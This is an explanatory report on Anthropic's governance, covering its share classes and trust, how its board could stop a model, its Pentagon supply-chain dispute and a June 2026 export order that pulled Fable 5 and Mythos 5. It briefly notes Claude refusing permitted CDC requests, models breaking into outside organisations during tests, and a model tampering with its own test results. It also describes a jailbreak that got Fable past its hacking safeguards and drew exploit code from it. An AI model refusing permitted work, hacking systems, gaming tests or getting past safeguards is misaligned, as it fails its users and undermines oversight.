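| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few special matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

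Class F is a single share whose voting weight adjusts so that it always carries 50.1% of the votes, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains. If the Class A shares carry 1,000 votes in total, the Class F share carries about 1,004. If Anthropic issues another 1,000 Class A shares, the figure rises to about 2,008. Anthropic's founders would therefore keep control however many Class A shares the company issued, whereas founders with a fixed ten votes per share would eventually lose control if their company kept selling ordinary shares.

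Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how to vote the Class F share. Amodei therefore needs three of the other six founders to vote with him. Some decisions require a larger majority. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share generally follows the split among Class A holders.

The founders had a practical reason to want this arrangement. They divided their stake roughly equally, so each has a modest share, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Together they own about 10% of the company, so with one vote per share, public shareholders could easily have outvoted them. Class F lets the founders decide who fills the three board seats that the trust does not control.

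Class N shares keep Anthropic's largest commercial partners out of these votes. *Anthropic-IPO* reports that seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, bought $26 billion of these non-voting shares alongside the public sale. The shares generally become voting Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The partners still have influence as suppliers. Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on computing from Google and $110 billion on computing from Amazon, regardless of how much it uses, and both companies sell access to Claude through their cloud services. They have some of the shutdown capability for Claude but no off-switch authority over it.

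Class E gives employees a vote but no extra claim on profits. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares the employee has pledged to charity. These votes matter most in a dispute over the trust itself.

### How trustees gain and lose their posts

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The founders helped choose the first trustees. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Neil Buddy Shah chairs the trust. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined, Anthropic published a statement in which Shah praised Cuéllar's background in law, governance and international affairs.

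A trustee who supports an unpopular decision must win over the other trustees within a year to keep the seat, but does not need the votes of investors or managers. This protects the trustees from the company fairly well, but if they choose badly, they have to correct it themselves. The trust agreement, which was not public in early October 2026, would determine whether they can remove a colleague before the year is up.

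Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and early member of the trust who has since left it, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. He can observe meetings of OpenAI's commercial board but cannot vote, making him the second Foundation director, after Kolter, without a vote on that board.

The trust gained its power over Anthropic's board in stages. At first it could elect one of five directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan for that number to rise to two and then three. The board later grew to seven seats, of which the trust controls four. On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan's appointment had given directors chosen by the trust a majority. Ewan Kingston, a business-ethics professor, answered "Kinda" to his own question of whether the company had kept its promise of a trust-elected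 majority.

By early October the trust's directors no longer outnumbered the others. The trust had filled only three of its four seats, with Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and former Microsoft executive Chris Liddell. The other three directors were Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

### Stopping a model against the chief executive's wishes

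Suppose the trustees conclude that a Claude model already in use is dangerous, and Amodei disagrees. They can advise the board and the company's leaders to withdraw it. If the directors they elected agree, those directors can take the matter to the board at once. If not, the trustees have to replace them.

Delaware law makes removing a director easy. Under Section 141(k) of the state's General Corporation Law, shareholders can normally remove a director with or without cause. If the company's charter gives one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, only that class votes on removing them without cause. The trust holds the only Class T share, so neither the founders nor the public can outvote it. Delaware also lets shareholders act in writing without a meeting unless the charter forbids it. Finding qualified people willing to join a board during such a dispute would probably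 take longer.

The next step is a board vote, which takes four votes if all seven directors are present. A Delaware board can act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing, so Dario Amodei could force a meeting by refusing to sign. The chair would usually call that meeting, and the chair is Daniela Amodei (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). The trust's directors might have to find another way to call it under the bylaws, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023 when they met without their chair.

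The trust loses its board majority if it leaves one of its seats vacant. Under the rules that loops describes from before the listing, the chief executive breaks a tie. In early October, all three directors chosen by the trust could have voted to stop a model and still lost, because a three-to-three split would have left the decision to Dario Amodei. They would have needed a vote from Razavi, Daniela Amodei or a fourth director chosen by the trust. The tie-break may have changed, because loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again for the listing.

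If the board votes for a stop and Amodei refuses to carry it out, the directors can dismiss him, but the trust cannot. A spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, and would not gain that power once it had its full number of directors (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). NDTV Profit reports that the prospectus sets the same limit. If the trust's directors dismissed him, Amodei would probably keep his seat on the board, because the founders' votes decide who holds it. A majority of the founders could remove him from the board, but they could not dismiss him as chief executive.

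The table below gives the votes and estimated times for each step. The times depend on the bylaws and on how much people cooperate.

| Step | Votes needed | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| The trustees advise the board to stop the model | Probably three of five trustees | Hours |
| The trustees replace directors who refuse | Probably three of five trustees | Hours to remove them, days or weeks to find successors |
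| The board orders the stop | Four of seven directors, if all attend | Hours or days, depending on the notice required for a meeting |
| The board dismisses a chief executive who disobeys | Four of seven directors, if all attend | Possibly the same meeting |
| Engineers withdraw the model | None, but they must cooperate | Minutes or hours |

A handful of engineers with the right access could carry out the last step, withdrawing a model. OpenAI's board, by contrast, had to keep a whole company working under a new chief executive. But Anthropic's board would also have to keep the model withdrawn, and if Amodei lost his job over the decision, employees' loyalty to the founders could matter a great deal. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, many with valuable shares.

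Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured customers and investors after the OpenAI crisis that the same thing could not happen at his company, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. When TheWrap asked the law professor Gillian Hadfield, who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, whether it could happen there, she answered, "Yes, I think we could". The powers in the table support Hadfield. Anthropic changed who chooses the directors, but a majority of them can still dismiss the chief executive, and the founders and employees can still resist.

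All these steps depend on the trustees and directors knowing about the problem. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had not seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. Management may therefore make the decision before the directors hear of it. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, goes further than other accounts by saying the trust can stop company decisions. If this means more than replacing directors, it probably refers to changes that need the trust's consent, such as changes to the trust's own share.

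Courts offer little help in an emergency. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its public purpose, so members of the public who might be harmed by a model cannot. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must own 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, about 24,000 shares would have been enough. The law also protects directors who made an informed and disinterested decision, unless no sensible person would have approved it.

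### Whether anyone can overrule the trust

When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the trust might be unable to do anything stockholders disliked, because they could overrule or abolish it. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later examined the company's charter, obtained from the state of Delaware. The charter set a specific voting threshold for changing the trust's powers, but the main concerns remained.

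The later evidence is mixed. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. In October, loops found no clause in the current charter that let stockholders override the trust. The charter allowed the trust's share to become an ordinary one only if the trust and large majorities of several share classes agreed. Loops presumed that the unpublished trust agreement still contained a way to dissolve the trust.

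Thezvi reads the later prospectus as allowing the founders and employees, voting together, to overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker writes that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties, which fits this reading if the founders and employees are among them. So some form of the 2023 provision has probably survived, but it seems to depend on different people.

That change matters more than the exact threshold. In 2023 the main fear was that investors would abolish the trust to make more money. If the founders and employees can now overrule it, the trust is vulnerable to the people whose decisions it is supposed to check. Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did, and they also appear to have a formal vote, presumably through Class E.

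One argument for giving employees this power is that they know the models better than outside trustees do. Basing their votes on charitable pledges also favours those who have given up some personal profit, and employees could correct trustees who were reckless or wrong. But employees work for the managers the trust oversees, and the charities they pledge to receive more when the share price rises.

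### When the founders leave

The founders' control ends if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days and a further period of 450 days then runs out, about 18 months in all. Anthropic then takes back the Class F share without payment. The employees' Class E shares expire at the same time, and Class A holders then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement.

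According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, the board then also becomes staggered, with three groups of directors. Under Delaware law, shareholders can remove a director from a staggered board only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. A director's vote to keep a model running, or to shut it down, would not normally count as cause by itself.

The effect on the trust depends on the charter's wording. If the charter preserves the trust's right to remove its own directors for any reason, the trustees can still replace all four within days. Otherwise, they have to wait for the directors' terms to end. If the four seats are spread over the three groups, the trustees would need three annual elections to replace all four directors, which takes more than two years.

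Slower removal could make the public more or less safe. It would protect directors from trustees who later changed their minds, whether those directors had shut down a profitable model or refused to shut down a dangerous one. Public investors would still elect only a minority of the board, however long they waited.

### The safety committee and the Nasdaq exemption

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, according to KSL. OpenAI's equivalent committee belongs to the nonprofit Foundation and has an explicit power to halt releases. At a Delaware company, a board committee generally has the authority that the board or the bylaws give it, and the board can usually change its membership. Whoever controls four votes on Anthropic's board can therefore probably decide how independent the committee is. The committee could still help in an emergency, because a few directors who regularly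 follow safety work will understand a warning sooner than a full board starting from the beginning.

The listing added little outside control over who sits on the board. Nasdaq usually requires most of a company's directors to be independent, and independent directors to oversee executive pay and board nominations. It exempts a "controlled company", in which one person, group or company holds more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect a majority of the board, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports. The exchange wrote this exemption for companies with dominant owners, but the trust has no economic stake in Anthropic. Anthropic must still have an independent audit committee, but otherwise the independence of its board depends more on the trustees' choices than on the exchange's rules.

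### The pledge to pause, and the pauses of 2026

Until February 2026, the trust's directors could also have appealed to a written pledge in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for developing dangerous models. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version of the policy took effect on 24 February. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the new version dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

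A serious argument for the change is that if Anthropic stops while an equally capable but less careful rival continues, the world may be no safer, and Anthropic loses its influence over how the technology develops. The prospectus makes a similar argument about slowing the whole field. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only with the rest of the industry. The argument's weakness is that every company can use it, and if they all do, none will stop.

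The change also makes it harder to argue for a pause in a board dispute. Under the old pledge, a director could have argued that the safeguards were inadequate and that the company's own rule therefore required it to stop. Now the director must also address how far ahead Anthropic is, which management is usually better placed to judge. The board can no longer say that the company promised a pause, though it can still order one for other reasons.

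Anthropic did pause some work a few months later. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes how the company halted external evaluations of its models' hacking ability and paused some riskier training environments for several weeks. These measures were limited and did not cut off customers' access to Claude.

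Management probably made these decisions, since they concerned particular tests and training environments and none of the trust's powers would have required its consent. If so, the pauses are evidence that Anthropic's leaders will stop some of their own work after an accident, but little evidence of whether the trust could make them stop against their will.

### Protection for the mission or for the founders

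The structure protects Anthropic from outside investors. Public shareholders cannot elect a majority of the board, and a hostile buyer could not gain one by acquiring Class A shares. In the filing, which Reuters saw and described in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (The Straits Times), the company warned that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests, even in the long term. Shutting down a system for safety reasons could be such a decision.

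The trust is also more clearly separate from the business than OpenAI's Foundation, whose board largely overlaps with the company's. This separation matters most in a conflict over shutting down a profitable model, when a person who sits on both boards would have the strongest reason to let it run.

The protection is much weaker against the founders. They helped select the original trustees, they control the votes for three directors, and they can apparently join with employees to overrule the trust. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He also called selecting five people to make such decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

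Anthropic divides the founders' power among seven people, while SpaceX concentrates power in Elon Musk. But the division would make little difference unless four of the seven sided against Amodei, and they have stayed together since they left OpenAI. The founders have also pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which lowers their personal reward for taking risks. They would still keep about $30 billion of combined stakes worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, or roughly $4 billion each.

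The trustees may also lack expertise in AI safety. Thezvi considers the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Experience in business and public policy helps trustees choose competent directors, but it is less useful for judging whether a model has tampered with its own test results. Trustees who cannot judge this themselves must rely on advice. If that advice comes mainly from Anthropic's management, their legal independence will not make their judgement much more independent.

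Anthropic could probably afford a short shutdown, but money would be an obstacle to a long one. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the company's revenue at $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $184 million a day. At that rate, withdrawing all its models for thirty days would lose Anthropic about $5.5 billion in revenue, roughly 4% of its $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. Lost customers would add to the cost. A shutdown lasting years would be much harder to afford because the company has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

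The trust's power to dismiss directors may already influence the company without anyone seeing it. A director who expects the trustees to object may raise a problem early, and Amodei may drop a plan he expects four directors to reject. But the public record would look the same if the trustees deferred to him. A clearer test would come if the trust's directors voted to withdraw a profitable model over Amodei's objection, and the founders and employees then had to decide whether to leave the trust in place.

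## The Pentagon and Anthropic: can a supplier switch off the state's AI?

Anthropic can withdraw Claude from its ordinary customers within hours, but it has no access to the copies that run inside US military systems. In March 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, nevertheless designated the company a supply-chain risk. One of the department's stated fears was that Anthropic would disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government later dropped the claim that the company could interfere with a running model, but still won one of the two lawsuits that followed the designation.

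### Two limits on the military's use of Claude

The fullest public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic, and the government's case appears in the order only as she quotes it.

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work. Anthropic's terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which generally means the use of weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous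 warfare.

Dario Amodei defended the two limits on different grounds. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, an objection that a better model might remove. His objection to surveillance, which a better model would strengthen, was that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six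 months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

### What the designation does

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two laws. Congress wrote the first, Section 3252, in 2010 to keep an "adversary" from sabotaging or subverting national-security systems. The second, Section 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers sabotage and other manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

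Either law lets the Pentagon exclude a company from the contracts and subcontracts the law covers, but neither takes the company's products off the general market. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude under Section 3252 for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic went much further, and the government conceded that no statute supported it. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

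Early in March the Pentagon's chief information officer also told its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Only government officials ordered a shutdown in this dispute. Pentagon staff and contractors had to carry it out, and the President can dismiss the Secretary who backed it without cause. A judge first reviewed the measures about four weeks after Trump and Hegseth announced them.

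### Refusing, changing and cutting off

The Pentagon conflated three powers that a supplier might have over a model when it complained about a private "veto". The evidence about each power is quite different.

| Power | What the Pentagon feared | What Anthropic could do with Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing certain uses in advance | A company overruling lawful military decisions | Set limits by contract, and train the model in ways that may make it decline some requests |
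| Changing the model later | A new version with hidden faults or new refusals | Offer a new version, which the Pentagon tests and may reject |
| Cutting it off | Claude failing during an operation | Stop offering new versions or contracts, but not stop a running copy |

The fear of a cut-off came mainly from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the four-page risk assessment behind the designation. In it he warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat if it felt someone had crossed the company's "redlines". In a court declaration on 17 March, he called such interference reasonably likely.

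Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector replied in declarations that a deployed model is static, and that the company cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asks it. Both had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government was well placed to contradict them and offered no evidence against them. It had begun auditing Anthropic's existing technology for intrusions and did not claim to have found any. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael dropped the warning about a live shut-off, and government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern".

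They then turned to the second power, arguing that Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to fit its own moral and policy views. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, rather than patch it like ordinary software. For government systems, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers then test the new model with prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, and the Pentagon decides whether to install the model.

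Tests done before approval can miss a fault that appears only in a situation the testers did not think to try, and the government is right that a model's inner workings are opaque. But the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other company's model, which left only its distrust of Anthropic in particular. The Pentagon could also decline an update and keep the version it had already tested, though that version would fall further behind as rival models improved.

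Anthropic could refuse uses in advance but could not enforce its refusals, because it could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude and had no technical way to hold the Pentagon to the contract. Michael's most serious complaint here concerned a meeting on 4 December 2025, at which he declared that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. Such a call could delay an urgent operation, so this requirement is the closest thing in the record to a live veto. However, it would have applied only to the two prohibited uses, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted a wider role in operations.

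A model can also refuse because of its training, whatever the contract allows. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. Such refusals don't require the AI company to intervene at the time, so they can happen even on a system it cannot reach.

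### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each law. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction in California suspending the Section 3252 designation and the wider orders from Trump and Hegseth until she could decide the case. She found that the government's reasons were probably a pretext for punishing criticism, according to Breaking Defense (2026). She also found that the government had given Anthropic no notice and had skipped safeguards that Congress required. If the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). Her order left the Pentagon free to change suppliers (Lin, 2026).

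On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the other case. The judges weighed the harm on each side without trying to answer the legal questions, which they called "novel and difficult". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them contrasting a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company with judges managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The judges did agree to hear the case quickly.

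By the hearing on 19 May, little of the argument was still about whether Anthropic could switch off the model in real time. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside "the concern about the kill switch in real time" and asked about the model's unpredictability. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

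Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She also held that Section 3252 concerns covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had bargained openly over a contract. The evidence included an email Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, saying "I think we are very close here" on a new contract. That is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage American forces. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the President had no power to order agencies to stop using its products.

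On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority read the 2018 law as not requiring malice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, even though the government had abandoned its claim about control after deployment. The majority treated the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedure as harmless. Henderson dissented because she read the law as also requiring malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*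 (2026).

Both rulings can stand because the two laws differ, but the judges disagreed about what had happened. Lin found that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for speaking out, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. They also seem to have read one incident differently. In Lin's account, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation, and Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection. Steptoe reports that the D.C. Circuit relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms.

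National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that, after the September ruling, the government may be able to use the 2018 law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A company could then lose its defence business for limiting use in advance, even if it had no power to interfere with a running system.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Section 4713 designation remains in force, while Lin's permanent injunction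 blocks the Section 3252 designation.

### The military's case and the supplier's

A military plans around equipment that works when needed, and soldiers could die if a model refused a task during an operation. A superior can replace an officer who refuses a lawful order, but nobody in government can replace Anthropic's directors. A future board could also add a limit that the present one would reject. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief on the government's side.

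This is a strong argument against depending on Anthropic but a weaker one for penalising the company, because the Pentagon could have bought from somebody else. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with a handover. The government's best reply is that the Pentagon also needed to keep Claude out of its contractors' products, although Michael did not give that reason in his assessment.

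The supplier's case starts with the phrase "all lawful uses", because the Pentagon's own lawyers are the first to decide what is lawful, and they work for a Secretary whom the President can dismiss. Congress and the courts are outside that chain of command, but they cannot act on a secret surveillance programme until they learn of it, which may be years after it starts. If every supplier drops its limits on use, the government can start such a programme without the agreement of anyone outside it.

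Hegseth answered that "unelected tech executives" should not decide the fate of the armed forces. Voters can remove a president but have no say over Amodei. Anthropic's limits were also a fairly weak check, since the company could not see whether the Pentagon kept to them. But they had some value, because an official who knows that a use breaches a signed contract has a specific violation to report. The designation makes other companies less likely to ask for such limits. In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's measures would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse.

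### Terms that could meet each worry

The fear of a cut-off is the easiest to settle by contract. The Pentagon already runs copies that Anthropic cannot reach. A contract could guarantee that this continues, let the Pentagon use its installed version for a fixed period after any break, and require Anthropic to help it move to another supplier. Having a second supplier's model tested and ready would protect the Pentagon even if Anthropic went bankrupt.

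The Pentagon already has a right to approve later changes, and it could add a right to keep the old version. It could also require Anthropic to disclose what each new model has learned to refuse, then check for undisclosed refusals by running the same mission prompts through both versions. The parties could address Swingle's "new red lines" by agreeing to keep the usage terms unchanged until the contract comes up for renewal.

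The supplier's worry calls for an outside check that does not depend on the supplier. The contract could keep the two limits but replace the telephone call to Anthropic with written exceptions, which a named official would have to report to Congress. Claude Gov already records a risk score for prompts, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. An auditor whom the Secretary cannot dismiss could check them for signs of prohibited use. Anthropic would gain some assurance without learning military secrets or being able to interrupt an operation.

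None of these terms helps if the Pentagon insists on every lawful use and the supplier insists on forbidding two of them. The Pentagon can then buy from a company with fewer objections, which leaves the public without the check, or Congress can write the two limits into law. If Congress did so, an "all lawful uses" clause would exclude both practices whichever company supplied the model, and no board would need a veto to prevent them.

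## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

Unlike the Pentagon, which runs copies of Claude that Anthropic cannot reach, ordinary customers send their requests over the internet to computers that Anthropic controls. A government can therefore cut these customers off by giving Anthropic an order that the company will obey. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave such an order on 12 June 2026. That evening, Anthropic withdrew its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all users worldwide, three days after releasing them.

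### The voluntary review ordered on 2 June

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

The signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells several departments to develop a classified test of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency will use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the developer and the government may choose those partners together. The rejected draft had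 allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The departments had 60 days to set this up, so the scheme did not yet exist when Fable came out.

Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence for new ones. But a later section preserves agency heads' existing legal powers, and Lutnick's include control of exports. His letter to Anthropic therefore did not breach the President's order. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter still fit badly with the policy behind the order, because a directive backed by criminal penalties is mandatory in effect.

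### Eighteen days of controls

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners who use it to defend their systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block apparent requests for help with hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable before its release on 9 June and had approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

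Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to obtain an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). A foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, which included some of Anthropic's engineers in California. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane.

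Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut out the Americans as well. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic staff and government officials then met almost daily. In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5 the next day.

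In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). In its own announcement, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic more specifically promised government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, with support from its staff and computing power. Much of this resembles what the executive order had invited developers to offer voluntarily a month before. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The exact terms of those commitments are not public.

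### Two accounts of the flaw

Both sides agree that the order followed a report of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. They disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and how Anthropic responded to the report.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the fullest version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown that it could get past Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and is one of its main suppliers of computing. Sacks said this enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to him, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused.

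Anthropic responded on the night of the shutdown with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only spoken evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any faults. It said the faults Fable found were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The statement does not mention a request to fix or withdraw the model.

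Anthropic's later testing mostly supported its view of how serious the flaw was. By 30 June the company had confirmed that Amazon's researchers were the source, and had run the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. But Anthropic also disclosed, as it had not in its first statement, that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. That is closer to Sacks's description than finding known faults is. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker ones.

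If those results are right, withdrawing Fable did little to hinder attackers, who could have switched to a rival model that evening. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the outcome. It also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable's old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong". That centre is part of the Commerce Department, so by Anthropic's account, experts in Lutnick's own department gave a high rating to the safeguards whose weakness had led him to issue the order.

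The government's best reply is that the jailbreak might have led to something worse. Anthropic itself says the model behind Fable's safeguards outperforms all but the most skilled human experts at exploiting software. A narrow jailbreak can lead to a broader one, and nobody could be sure that Friday afternoon how far this one went. Anthropic also had some evidence against that worry, because testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

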